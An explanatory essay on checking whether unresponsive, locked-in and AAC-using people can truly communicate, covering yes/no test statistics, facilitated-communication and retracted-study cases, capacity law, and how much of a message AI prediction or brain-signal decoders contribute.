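Moving on request shows that a person can control the movement, but not that they can answer a question. To test whether they can, the examiner asks questions whose answers are already on record, such as "Is your name Anna?" or "Do you have a brother?" Half the questions should have "yes" as the correct answer and half "no", in random order. If looking up means "yes", someone whose eyes drift upwards whatever the question would score 100% on a list where every correct answer is "yes", but 50% on a balanced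 one.

In facilitated communication, helpers who knew the answer supplied it without realising. So nobody who supports the person's arm should know the answer, and neither should whoever decides whether a faint movement was a blink. Software can cause the same problem, because a system that has the person's profile and hears the question can work out an answer, such as a name, without the person's input. A message-passing test, in which the person sees a picture and is then asked about it, avoids this if the system is off while the picture is shown. The tester can then switch the system on and ask, "Was it an apple?"

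The tester then needs to know how good a score luck alone could produce. Suppose there are *n* questions and the person has probability *p* of getting each one right. The probability of scoring at least *k* is:

P(at least *k* right) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), adding the terms for every *i* from *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* of the *n* questions right. For someone who is guessing, *p* is one half. Twenty guesses can produce 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, with 10 right on average. Of these patterns, 21,700 have 15 or more right, so a guesser gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time.

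| Questions | Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that someone right 70% of the time passes | Chance that someone right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 42% | 80% |
| 40 | 27 | 2% | 70% | 98% |

A person whose true accuracy is 80% fails the 20-question test about one time in five, so one failure does not prove that the ability is absent. Ten questions are too few for anyone whose accuracy is less than excellent. Forty are much better if the person can stay awake for them. The tester can spread them over several sittings.

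A pass also calls for some caution when few of the people tested can answer. Suppose a hospital tests 100 unresponsive patients, of whom 10 can answer correctly 80% of the time and 90 cannot answer. About eight of the 10 will pass, along with about two of the 90. One pass in five would then be due to luck, which is a good reason to repeat the test with new questions before relying on the answers.

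### Tiredness and bad days

People with severe brain injuries sleep a lot, may not want to follow tiring instructions and sometimes become delirious for long periods. Dworschak reports that testers therefore need to repeat the test over several weeks to avoid missing someone. *Assessing Command-Following and Communication With Vibro-Tactile P300 Brain-Computer Interface Tools*, a study of 12 unresponsive patients, describes one whose first session was unpromising but whose second and fourth suggested that communication was possible.

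Repeating the 20-question test until the patient passes raises a guesser's chance of passing from 2% in one session to about 10% in five and 19% in ten. The tester should fix the number of sessions beforehand and count every answer from all of them. Alternatively, the tester can treat the first pass as provisional and require a second one straight afterwards. A guesser passes twice in a row about once in 2,300 attempts.

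It helps to keep sessions short and hold them when the family finds the person most alert, well away from doses of sedating drugs. The tester also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop, because a tester who decides during the session that the patient is too tired may end up discarding wrong answers and keeping right ones.

### Rom Houben

Houben's car crashed in 1983. Steven Laureys, a neurologist at the University of Liège, later found signs of consciousness in scans of his brain. In November 2009, *Belgian says he was alert but mute for 23 years* (Casert, 2009) reported that Houben was now communicating with one finger on a touchscreen, and quoted him as describing "utter powerlessness". A speech therapist stood behind him and supported his hand as he typed.

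Laureys said at the time that he had ruled out the therapist as the author. He told an interviewer that he had shown Houben some car keys, and that the first word Houben then gave him was "key". According to KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010), Laureys later accepted that the therapist might have been in the room and seen the keys. When he tried to repeat the test with the same therapist, the typed replies were refusals, such as "You don't trust me".

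A different helper agreed to a proper test. On 4 February 2010, members of a Belgian sceptics' group sent her out of the room, showed Houben a large printed word and read it to him several times. According to an account by people from the group in Skeptical Inquirer (2010), when she came back the pair typed a real word, but the wrong one. They also typed the wrong answer for a simple drawing. When the testers hid the keyboard from her in the middle of an answer, the typing turned to gibberish and stopped. One of Laureys's assistants then played words to Houben through headphones, and none of them appeared in the typing. Laureys's own series of tests used spoken words and 15 objects, and the typing did not identify any of them.

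These tests show that the messages did not come from Houben, but Laureys's team remained fairly sure that he was conscious because his brain activity looked close to normal. If he was, he had been hearing other people's words presented as his own and could not object. Staff at his care home had spent two years looking for a way for him to signal with his eyes or any other part of his body and had found none, and his answers with the foot switch had been unreliable. Because he could not dependably say yes or no, the elaborate sentences attributed to him should have been a warning.

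Laureys also said that another patient with a similar brain injury had typed 15 correct answers with a helper. Skeptical Inquirer reports that he would not give the details, so this patient cannot count as evidence for the method, but Laureys was right to conclude that every case needs its own check.

### Yes and no from completely locked-in patients

People with late-stage ALS can lose even their eye movements. In 2017 a group at the University of Tübingen, led by Niels Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary, reported getting yes-or-no answers from four such patients with more than 70% accuracy. They used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain.

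Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the published data. His paper *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019) explains one error. The group had averaged each sensor's readings over all the questions and sessions, then compared "yes" with "no" across 20 sensors as though each sensor were independent evidence. Because sensors on the same head record nearly the same thing, tiny chance differences looked significant.

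Spüler tested the group's method by shuffling the labels, so that "yes" and "no" no longer matched what the patient had heard. The method still found a significant difference in all ten shuffles. When he trained his own program to tell the answers apart, it was right 49.4% of the time, and no better than chance on any of 42 days. Anyone offered a yes-or-no decoder can ask its makers for the same shuffle test.

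The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, investigated. Its *Scientific Misconduct* says that the researchers had not filmed all the examinations, though they claimed they had, and had left out a great deal of data without making this clear. Scientific American reports that an expert commissioned by the DFG confirmed Spüler's findings. The journal withdrew the paper in December 2019. Its *Retraction* notice records that the researchers stood by their results and declined to sign. The DFG did not rule on whether the method could work.

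*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos, Birbaumer and colleagues, March 2022) describes a different approach, used with a man with ALS who could no longer control his eyes reliably. Surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in parts of his brain that control movement. At first, neither asking him yes-or-no questions nor having him imagine moving his hands, tongue and feet produced a usable signal. After almost three months, the researchers had a computer play a tone whose pitch followed the firing rate of a few of his brain cells, and he learned to control the pitch. He answered "yes" by holding the tone high and "no" by holding it low.

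Each day began with a test in which the computer played a high or low target tone and he tried to match it. He usually went on to spelling only if he succeeded in 80% of trials. On 28 of 135 days he never reached that standard. In the tests just before spelling he matched 4,936 of 5,700 tones, or 87%. To spell, he listened to a synthetic voice reading out groups of letters and then single letters, and answered yes or no to each. He spelled about one letter a minute. On 44 of the 107 days when he tried to spell, three people independently judged that he had written something intelligible. Many of his messages were about his care, including a request for "no shirts but socks" at night.

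Random yes-or-no choices would almost never spell out a request like that. At the start he also correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's when asked. This is far better evidence than the 2017 paper offered, but it comes from one man, and the researchers had to readjust the system by hand during the day. Two of them had also recently been found to have misrepresented data, so it would be valuable for another team to repeat the study. The DFG's sanctions on Birbaumer ended in January 2023 under a settlement, which the DFG says did not amount to a rehabilitation.

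Some patients who seem completely locked in may also have lost awareness. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* argues this for some people with end-stage ALS, but also shows why failure to control a communication device is weak evidence of lost awareness. The device plays the words "yes" and "no", and the user answers by attending to one of them. Seventeen of 18 healthy people could use it. Of four people with advanced ALS, two had perfect control and two did no better than chance. Three people with locked-in syndrome, who were conscious, could not control it either.

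### Hidden awareness

Some patients who don't move when asked can still follow instructions in their heads. In 2010 researchers in Cambridge and Liège asked 54 patients to imagine playing tennis or walking around their homes, which activate different areas of the brain. Five could do it. One of them, a 29-year-old man who had been unresponsive for seven years, answered questions such as whether his father's name was Thomas by imagining tennis for "yes" and his home for "no". *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* gives his score as five out of six. Someone guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the score alone doesn't rule out guessing. The brain activity is better evidence, since noise would rarely activate the right area on request.

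*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, covers 353 patients at six centres. Using brain scans and EEGs, it found signs of hidden command-following in 60 of the 241 patients (25%) who did not visibly follow commands. The same tests missed more than 60% of the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow them. The centres used different methods, and the proportion of patients found to have hidden command-following ranged from 2% to 45%.

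Some of the positive results may be false. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published methods for detecting command-following on EEG recordings of patients who had been given no command. Seven methods flagged no more than 7% of patients, but the other three flagged between 14% and 23%. One of those three was the pass mark from the 12-patient study in which a first session failed and later ones succeeded. With seven attempts per patient, it flagged 63% of patients.

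This fault can sometimes be fixed. Correcting the statistics in another of the three tests cut its false positives from 23% to under 1%, and it still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement. A hospital that wants to use such a test should ask how often it detects a response when the patient hasn't been asked for one, and whether that figure accounts for repeated testing.

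Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (October 2026) reported that unresponsive intensive-care patients had raised and lowered a tone through EEG electrodes on the scalp. The man with the implant learned the same skill before he could spell, but these patients did not need surgery. Jan Claassen, who led the study, calls it "only a first step", and the patients have not yet answered questions this way.

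### The four abilities in law

A dependable yes or no lets a person express a decision, but the person must also be able to make one. In England and Wales the test comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. People are unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to it, including the likely consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing;
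- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by talking, signing or any other means.

"Any other means" can include a blink. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the test "functional" because it concerns how the person makes the decision, and state that the first three abilities cover the vast majority of cases. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough.

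Section 1 of the Act forbids treating people as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. Being able to follow an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as understanding. For someone who cannot speak, the practicable steps would include finding the best movement for signalling, choosing a good time of day, and bringing in a speech therapist and a suitable communication aid. An assessor who has tried only speech, or only one kind of switch, has not yet taken all of these steps.

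Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time", and the cause may be temporary. Someone may be able to choose between two care homes but not follow the terms of a property sale, or may manage both in the morning and neither by evening. A diagnosis or an unusual appearance is not enough to establish incapacity. The assessor must find that the person more likely than not lacks capacity. One failed set of 20 questions may not be enough to show this, especially if nobody has tried a second movement for signalling yes or no.

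### A finding reversed

In an invented case, Ruth, who is 58, has had a brainstem stroke and can neither speak nor swallow safely. Her doctors want to know whether she will accept a feeding tube through the wall of her abdomen. Late one afternoon, a doctor asks her 20 questions with known answers and tells her to squeeze his hand once for yes and twice for no. Her hand is weak and goes into spasm, and she gets 11 right. Random answers would score at least that high 41% of the time. The doctor records that she cannot communicate a decision, and the team prepares to decide for her.

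A speech therapist points out that nobody has checked whether Ruth can answer with her eyes. The next morning, with her glasses on, Ruth looks up for yes and down for no. A colleague who cannot hear the questions writes down each movement. Ruth gets 18 of 20 right, a score that guessing would produce about once in 5,000 attempts. Two days later she gets 17 right on a new list.

So far the therapist has shown only that Ruth can communicate. She now explains the tube with drawings, including what is likely to happen without it, and checks Ruth's understanding with questions that mix true and false statements. When she asks, "Would the tube go in through your nose?", Ruth answers no. At the end of the session she asks some of the questions again in different words, and Ruth still answers correctly.

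Weighing is harder to check with only yes-or-no questions, because the assessor supplies all the reasons. The therapist therefore sets up a keyboard that Ruth can control with her eyes, and switches off word prediction so that Ruth chooses every letter. It takes her 20 minutes to write "try 3 months then stop if no better", an option nobody had offered her.

Ruth has capacity to decide about the tube, and the first finding no longer stands. The doctors now need her consent, and she has told them what she will consent to. If they later ask her about selling her house, or a chest infection leaves her drowsy before the three months are up, somebody will have to assess her again.

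## Choosing how much of a message the AI writes

In the invented case, Ruth took 20 minutes to write eight words without word prediction. That time was worth taking for a decision about a feeding tube, but the pace is too slow for conversation over dinner. Software can do more of the writing, from guessing the next word to answering other people with no input from the user. Whoever sets up a communication aid has to choose how much help it gives, and may want different settings for different conversations.

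The table shows what a person would enter to produce the message "I want to stop the new tablets" with different amounts of help, and the most information, in bits, that those entries could carry. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

| Help from the software | What the person enters | Most the entries can carry |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 24 letters | 113 bits |
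| Next-word prediction | The first letter of each word, then a choice from four suggested words | 47 bits |
| Abbreviation expansion | The first letter of each word, then a choice from four suggested sentences | 35 bits |
| Sentence completion | "I want to", then a tap to accept the rest | 34 bits |
| Whole-sentence suggestions | A choice from four suggested sentences | 2.3 bits |
| Automatic reply | Nothing | 0 bits |

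### Measuring the person's share

A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log2(*N*) bits. A letter is one of 26, so typing one carries at most 4.7 bits, and typing five carries at most 23.5. Someone who sees four suggested sentences can pick one or none, so the choice has five possible outcomes and carries at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, roughly half as much as typing one letter.

These are upper limits, because some letters are much more likely than others, and a "u" after a "q" carries almost no information. Choices also carry less when they nearly always go the same way. If a device offers one sentence at a time and the person accepts 95% of them, each response carries about 0.3 bits on average. If the person accepts every sentence, the responses carry no information. Refusals are therefore worth recording, because someone who never refuses may agree with every suggestion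 or may just be pressing the button.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn the same idea into a percentage. Their measure compares how surprising the finished text is to a language model before and after the model receives the person's input:

share = [I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)] / I(*y*), where I(*y*) = −log2 p(*y*) and I(*y* | *x*) = −log2 p(*y* | *x*)

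Here *y* is the finished text, *x* is what the person entered, and p is the probability the model gives to the text. Suppose that with no input the model would produce the sentence about tablets once in a billion attempts, so the sentence carries 30 bits of information. Given the letters "I w t s t n t", the model produces it one time in four, which leaves 2 bits. The letters account for the other 28 bits, so the person's share is 93%. If the person had only picked the sentence from a list of four, their share would be at most 8%.

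To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had language models write news articles, poems and abstracts from a full draft, a summary, a title or only a subject. The measured human share fell in that order. They also asked people which of two texts owed more to its human author, and the answers matched the measure in 96% of 1,500 pairs. However, they used only pairs whose scores were far apart, and none of the texts came from people who use AAC.

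A serious weakness of the measure is that it counts every part of a message equally. In the sentence-completion row of the table, the person supplies up to 34 bits, but 33 of them are for "I want to". The treatment depends on the next word, "stop", which the software writes and the person contributes to with only a single tap. The total would be the same if the software had written "start".

A message with a low score can still be the person's own. A patient who answers "yes" to a surgeon's clear question supplies at most one bit, but the decision can be entirely the patient's. Someone who finds exactly the sentence they had in mind scores no higher than someone who taps at random. The score is useful for comparing two settings of a device, or for noticing that a person contributes less as the day goes on, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular message is safe to act on.

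### Letters, words and abbreviations

With word prediction, the person starts each word and confirms it, so a wrong guess is easy to see and ignore. Pease and Griffiths, in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, recall that people once worried that even word prediction was "putting words in people's mouths". Prediction saves a modest amount of effort, and reading a list of suggestions after each letter takes attention. It works worst on words to which the model gives a low probability, such as surnames. Frisch and colleagues recommend testing a device by asking people to write messages that they expect it to handle poorly.

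Some people do not want to communicate faster. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024), in *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, interviewed 12 autistic adults who use AAC, most of them part-time. All wanted to be able to type at least occasionally, but two found typing more tiring than choosing picture symbols. Another said that using symbols "forces me to slow down and think".

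Abbreviation expansion saves more typing. The person enters the first letter of each word and the software proposes whole sentences that fit. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, SpeakFaster. In simulations it saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29% to 60% faster with it than with their usual kind of keyboard. Nineteen people without disabilities, typing by hand on a phone, had similar keystroke savings, but their speed hardly changed. The benefit seems to depend on how much time and effort each keystroke takes.

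*Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes KWickChat, a related system that builds a reply from a few keywords and the conversation so far. KWickChat cut keystrokes by about 71%. The person chooses only the topic and the software generates what is said about it, so "tablets" and "doctor" could become a complaint, a question or a thank-you.

First letters narrow down a message more than keywords do, but they are still ambiguous. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) gives the example "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", which could mean "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". A listener would notice if the wrong one came out. But the letters for "I want to stop the new tablets" also fit "I want to start the new tablets", and nobody would notice that mistake from the wording. The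 keyboard that Lacosse and colleagues simulated keeps ten common words in full, including "not". This prevents one way of reversing a sentence, but the keyboard could still confuse "start" with "stop", or "can" with "can't".

Lacosse and colleagues tested whether knowing the situation resolves the ambiguity of abbreviated sentences. They gave Google's large language model Gemini 3 Pro the abbreviation of a sentence and asked for five possible expansions. In some conditions they added the speaker's mood and purpose, the objects in view or a description of the scene. A second, smaller model judged whether any of the five meant the same as the original. With full context, at least one did in about 88% of cases. For opening remarks that people had written about photographs, the best figure was 73%, about twice the rate without context. Naming the objects in view helped most.

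The 88% is probably higher than anyone would get in daily life. A language model wrote the test sentences from a particular scene, mood and purpose, and Gemini received the same details as clues. In real conversation, people often talk about things that are not in the room. No AAC users took part, and the abbreviations contained no typing errors. Even at 88%, about one list in eight doesn't contain the right sentence, and a person who types slowly may settle for the closest suggestion.

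Context can also make the choice for the person. If software guesses from a patient's expression that she is unhappy, it may put "stop the new tablets" at the top of the list and leave "start" off. Lacosse and colleagues compared two ways of supplying such clues. The first describes them in words in the model's instructions. The second, called activation steering, records how a clue changes the numbers inside the model, then adds that change while the model works from the letters alone. In an open model, steering worked about as well as written instructions for mood and purpose, while written instructions worked well for objects. Written instructions have another advantage in a communication aid, because the device can show them to the user and she can correct a description such as "the speaker is frustrated", which she could not do with a list of numbers.

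### Choosing among finished sentences

When the AI suggests whole sentences, the person only has to tap or enter a few words. Xu and colleagues describe three tools that Valencia and colleagues built in 2023 for a study with AAC users. One lengthened a short reply, another answered questions from a paragraph of background that the user had stored, and a third turned a few words into a polite request. The users were interested but cautious. They worried that listeners would think they were unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort.

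Speed matters most in jokes, which fail if they come late. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AAC users about humour. Six said they were always falling behind the conversation. Three said timing mattered more than saying exactly what they meant, and four said the opposite.

The team then built four tools that listened to a conversation and suggested jokes. In one, the user selected parts of the transcript to joke about. Another offered keywords from the conversation, and a third prompted the user for keywords and then for associations with them. The fourth, called Full-auto, showed the joke the model picked as best, which the user could edit, replace or speak. Five people tried the tools in role-played conversations of 6 to 12 minutes, such as ordering a pizza with absurd toppings.

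The transcript tool did best at matching what people meant to say. One participant used it to generate a line calling a change from a trench coat to a dinosaur costume "quite the wardrobe malfunction", then added "... or is it?" to make it more sarcastic. But of the four people who tried Full-auto, three rated it effective and one was neutral. One of the four called it the best so far because it was simple. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that people will give up some control when timing is critical. The study is too small to show how many people would, and its results may not apply to messages that could do more harm than a failed joke.

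The study also shows that the tool with the most control in principle may give some people the least. Two participants, who used a joystick mouse and eye gaze, struggled to scroll through the transcript and never selected anything from it. A person who can move very little may be able to use only a single button that accepts whatever the model wrote.

Frisch and colleagues expect that people will also accept longer predictions more readily as they tire, and suggest that devices could offer more of them at such times. This would save effort, but a tired person's tap is weaker evidence of what they want. The researchers' other suggestions are safer. A device could rely less on its language model when the user keeps making corrections. Researchers could record how often people accept a sentence that is only close enough, and ask them to review their logs and rate whether each sentence expressed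 what they meant.

People can get much of the speed a language model offers by writing sentences beforehand. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues, in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine adults who prepare for meetings this way. One who runs meetings has a button for asking whether everyone agrees. Pressing it gives the device little information, but he wrote the words himself and the device repeats them exactly. However, nobody can prepare for everything, and one participant asked how he could know what other people would say to him.

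Stored phrases are the person's own only if the person chose them. Griffiths and colleagues point out that designers and helpers choose many of the phrases on existing devices, so doubts about who is speaking predate language models.

### A model trained on one man's messages

A model that has learned from a person's own messages should need less correction, because its suggestions start from how that person talks. *I, Robot?* gives the most detailed account of using one, a system that lead author Tobias Weinberg built for himself. Weinberg, who lost his speech as a teenager, types on his phone in large letters and shows people the screen, because he finds that readers imagine a better tone than a synthetic voice can produce.

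From November 2024 to May 2025, an app recorded everything he typed in face-to-face conversation, a total of 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. He and his colleagues took out the messages he did not want to disclose, and a filter for offensive language removed another 269. They used the rest to adjust GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller language models, by cutting each message after every word and training the model to supply what came next. Of the several models they tried, this one sounded most like him, including when he mixed English with Argentine Spanish.

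He used the result as his main communication aid from June to August 2025. Each time he pressed the space bar, the app showed a continuation after the cursor. He could accept all of it, accept only the first few words or keep typing. The model had access only to the message he was writing, not to anything the other person had said.

In those three months he wrote 6,564 messages and accepted suggestions in 153 of them, or 2.3%. In 114 of the 153 he accepted every suggested word. He accepted 7.5 words on average, most often just one, and once accepted 55. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without.

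The gain in speed is uncertain. His speed varied from message to message by far more than the difference between the two averages, with standard deviations of 70.8 and 28.1 words a minute. He also chose when to accept a suggestion, and may have done so mostly when a sentence was long and easy to predict. The paper calls the improvement marginal.

Weinberg and colleagues take the 114 complete acceptances as a sign that the model's output closely matched what he meant. But these come from the small minority of messages in which he accepted anything. Acceptance also did not always mean he had intended the words. While he was describing a piece of research, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not planned to say this, but he kept it because it was accurate.

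He is still the author of that message because he read the addition, knew it was true and could easily have ignored it. The idea came from the model, which was harmless here. In a conversation about treatment, an equally smooth ending such as "and I'm happy to go ahead" could commit a patient to something she had not considered.

The model was most useful when he explained his research. In one meeting at a technology company, he accepted nine suggestions in full, totalling 74 words. The model was least useful when the subject was unfamiliar or he was in a hurry. While helping a friend fix some code, he rejected every suggestion in 66 of 68 messages, and at an airport he rejected all 130 suggestions. Over time he noticed that the model was pulling his conversations towards familiar subjects and phrases.

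The recording changed how he spoke before the model existed. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman because he did not want the model to learn them. He went back to his old notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbour. This self-censorship and the filtering made the model more polite than he was. He was content with part of that result, because he preferred to do his own swearing and did not trust the model to judge when it was appropriate.

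The model's suggestions included private details, such as parts of his family history that he had mentioned only once or twice in the training messages. They also included references to his religion when he was introducing himself at an academic event. The team had deliberately fitted the model very closely to his messages, which probably made it more like him but also more likely to repeat them. People often read his screen as he typed, so a suggestion could reveal something even if he rejected it. Some mistook suggestions for his own words, and one friend said he was always wondering "if you or AI is talking to me".

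In 35 diary entries, he rated his control over how the app represented him at 3.94 out of 5 on average. This is the experience of one man, who both designed the app and judged the results. He also reads easily and types quickly for someone who uses AAC, so his low acceptance rate tells us little about how often someone who writes two words a minute would accept suggestions. Weinberg and colleagues limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments who can review what the model suggests.

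### When the device answers by itself

Automatic replies require no effort from the person, who contributes nothing at the time. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this resembles facilitated communication (FC). They use casuistry, a method in ethics that settles a new case by comparing it with an old one that people have already judged. When a device replies unprompted, or works from a profile that somebody else wrote, the model or the profile's writer takes the facilitator's place, and the listener credits the person with the words.

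Their argument applies when the prompting comes from another person or from the device, so it does not cover every communication aid with a language model in it. It does not apply to someone who types three words and chooses among the expansions, because that person has supplied something for the sentence to express. It does apply when someone else writes the person's profile, even if the profile is kind and accurate. Facilitators were sincere too. A daughter who writes that her father loves football may be right and still be deciding what he talks about.

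Researchers who study conversation could reply that all speakers rely on their partners, who finish their sentences, guess at half-said words and work out a shared meaning with them. People who use AAC depend on this more than most, and combine their devices with gestures, sounds and looks that a partner has to interpret. Some researchers conclude that it matters less who authored which part. It seems odd to let a wife guess what her husband means but forbid his device to do so.

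When the wife asks, "Do you mean the hospital?", everyone can hear that she is guessing, and her husband can shake his head. But when the device says "I want to go to the hospital" in his voice, its guess sounds like his own statement. Griffiths and colleagues accept that people make meaning together, but say that those involved must share an understanding of where the meaning came from. The software would meet that condition if it presented its guess to him privately as a question and spoke only after he confirmed it.

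The other reply is that the user can refuse the AI's suggestions, unlike in facilitated communication, where the helper controlled the hand that would have typed the refusal. Unlike a facilitator, a device can also record exactly which words it suggested and which the person entered.

A right to refuse protects only someone who can use it. The person has to understand the sentence and have time to read it before the device speaks. Refusing has to be about as easy as accepting, and doing nothing has to count as a refusal. A device that speaks after three seconds unless the user presses "cancel" doesn't protect anyone who needs five seconds to press a switch. Weinberg could ignore a suggestion by typing the next letter, which takes about as little effort as a refusal can.

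Pease and Griffiths describe authorship as a spectrum and say the right balance between user and software changes with the conversation. The same person may want the software to supply a quick joke at a party but want every word to be her own at the solicitor's. Automatic replies are at the far end of the spectrum because the person takes no part in the message.

### Children still learning language

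Adults who lose their speech usually know what they want to say, but a child who is learning language through a device may not yet have a finished thought to express. According to Griffiths and colleagues, such children need more time in each conversation to enter their words, and many more conversations over the years to work out what they think. AI sentence generation shortens the time spent entering words, but it may take away the practice children need to develop their own thoughts.

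In one example, a speech therapist talks with a child about a photograph. She asks how the child was feeling that day, and the child selects "nervous". She asks who the story is about, then points to someone else in the picture, and the child answers "me" and "Mom". The therapist writes each answer on a large sheet of paper. A language model could produce a complete, grammatical anecdote from the photograph and the word "nervous". The child would then have no reason to mention the mother, or to decide whether she mattered to the story.

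Adults also expand what children say, which helps the children learn. If a child says "dog run" and a parent answers "Yes, the dog is running", the child hears a fuller sentence and everyone knows the parent said it. When a communication device says the fuller sentence as though the child had composed it, an adult may overestimate what the child can say, and the child may never get a chance to try composing it.

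This is a prediction based on how children learn, and Griffiths and colleagues do not cite a trial in which generated sentences held a child back. Limiting generation also has a drawback, because a child who is too slow to join in gets less practice at conversation. A reasonable compromise is to use stored or predicted phrases when speed matters and the content is routine, such as when buying an ice cream, and to leave sentence generation off when the child is telling a story or giving an opinion.

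### Matching the AI's share to the message

The software should write no more than the person can check. If a mistake would be hard to undo, the person should enter the words the decision depends on. The table applies this rule to different users, where "easy to undo" covers chat, jokes and ordering coffee, and "hard to undo" covers consent, money, accusations and where to live.

| The person | If a mistake is easy to undo | If a mistake is hard to undo |
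|---|---|---|
| Understands the wording and can refuse it easily | Anything up to whole sentences, including from a model trained on their messages | Enters the deciding words in full; prediction may help with the rest |
| Understands the wording, but refusing is slow or tiring | Word prediction, abbreviations and phrases they stored themselves; whole sentences when rested | Spells the message without suggestions, or prepares it over several days |
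| Cannot check the wording | Words or pictures the person selects, which the device speaks exactly as selected | The same, and nobody acts on the output alone |

The row that suits a person can change within a day. Someone with ALS may check every word in the morning and accept whatever the AI suggests by evening, so the setting should follow the person's current condition, not the diagnosis. People with aphasia or dementia may belong in the bottom row even if they can press the buttons quickly.

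The table leaves out automatic replies because the person has no chance to check them. The one exception is a holding phrase that the person wrote and chose to automate, such as "I'm typing, please wait".

For the message about tablets, the patient could use an abbreviation for most of the sentence but should type "stop" in full. The doctor should then ask what she wants to happen with the tablets, so that she answers again without seeing a suggestion. Suggestions can also narrow what a person thinks of asking for. Ruth might never have proposed a three-month trial of the feeding tube if she had been looking at four suggested answers that all meant yes or no.

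The person needs a way to change the setting without help, in the middle of a conversation if necessary. If she has to ask a relative to turn off the suggestions, the relative decides how much of the message the AI writes.

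## Decoding impaired speech and brain signals

Software that decodes brain activity or slurred speech produces a single sentence, with no indication of which words the signal supported and which the language model supplied. This makes the software's contribution harder to see than when someone picks from a list of sentences it suggested.

### How a speech implant works

An area of the brain called the speech motor cortex controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. In people with ALS, it can still become active when they try to speak, and electrodes placed there can record the activity.

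The best-documented user is Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who has used an implant at home for nearly two years. He and Nicholas Card, who led the study at the University of California, Davis, describe the experience in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. Harrell remembers feeling pure elation at the first session, when the decoder "simply worked".

Card and colleagues explain how the system turns an attempt to speak into text. Each of the 256 electrodes picks up electrical pulses from nearby nerve cells. Every 20 milliseconds, the software records the number of pulses and the strength of the signal at each electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these measurements to assign a probability to each of the 39 speech sounds of American English and to silence.

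A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequences that best fit the sounds. Words appear on the screen about a quarter of a second after he tries to say them. When he stops, the software goes over the whole sentence again, keeps the 100 most likely versions and uses a large language model to choose among them. With the newest decoder, this typically takes 1.8 seconds, and more than five for a sentence of 20 or more words.

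The network learns from sentences whose wording is known, either because Harrell read them from a screen or because he marked them as correct. It keeps adjusting while he talks because his brain signals drift from day to day.

The language model is necessary because some words, such as "two", "too" and "to", consist of the same sounds, so no recording of the speech motor cortex could distinguish them. The network also confuses similar sounds, and the language model usually corrects these errors because only one of the possible words makes sense.

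### The decoding rule

A decoder of this kind gives every candidate sentence a score:

score = P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

P(signal | sentence) is the evidence, the probability of the recorded signal if the person were trying to say that sentence. P(sentence) is the prior, the probability the language model assigns to the sentence without using the signal. The device shows or speaks the sentence with the highest score. The system's confidence is that score divided by the total for all the candidates.

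Suppose someone tries to say "I do not want it". The signal fits this sentence three times as well as "I do want it", but the language model assigns "I do want it" ten times the probability. If these are the only candidates, the refusal scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the acceptance scores 1 × 10 = 10. The system outputs "I do want it" with a confidence of 10/13, or 77%.

The arithmetic is correct. If people did say "I do want it" ten times as often, a decoder that followed this rule would be right in 77% of cases with a signal like this one. But the ten-to-one figure describes people in general, and this speaker is refusing something.

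The table shows what happens to the same two sentences when the signal is clearer or weaker.

| How strongly the signal favours "I do not want it" | What the system says | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 1 | "I do not want it" | 75% |
| 10 to 1 | Either, a tie | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | "I do want it" | 77% |
| 1 to 1 (the signal gives no information) | "I do want it" | 91% |

The system's confidence score is highest when the person's signal has contributed nothing, because the language model then generates the sentence alone. A high score therefore does not show that the signal was clear. To judge that, a buyer would need to see two separate measures: how well the signal supports the sentence, and how probable the language model rates the sentence without the signal.

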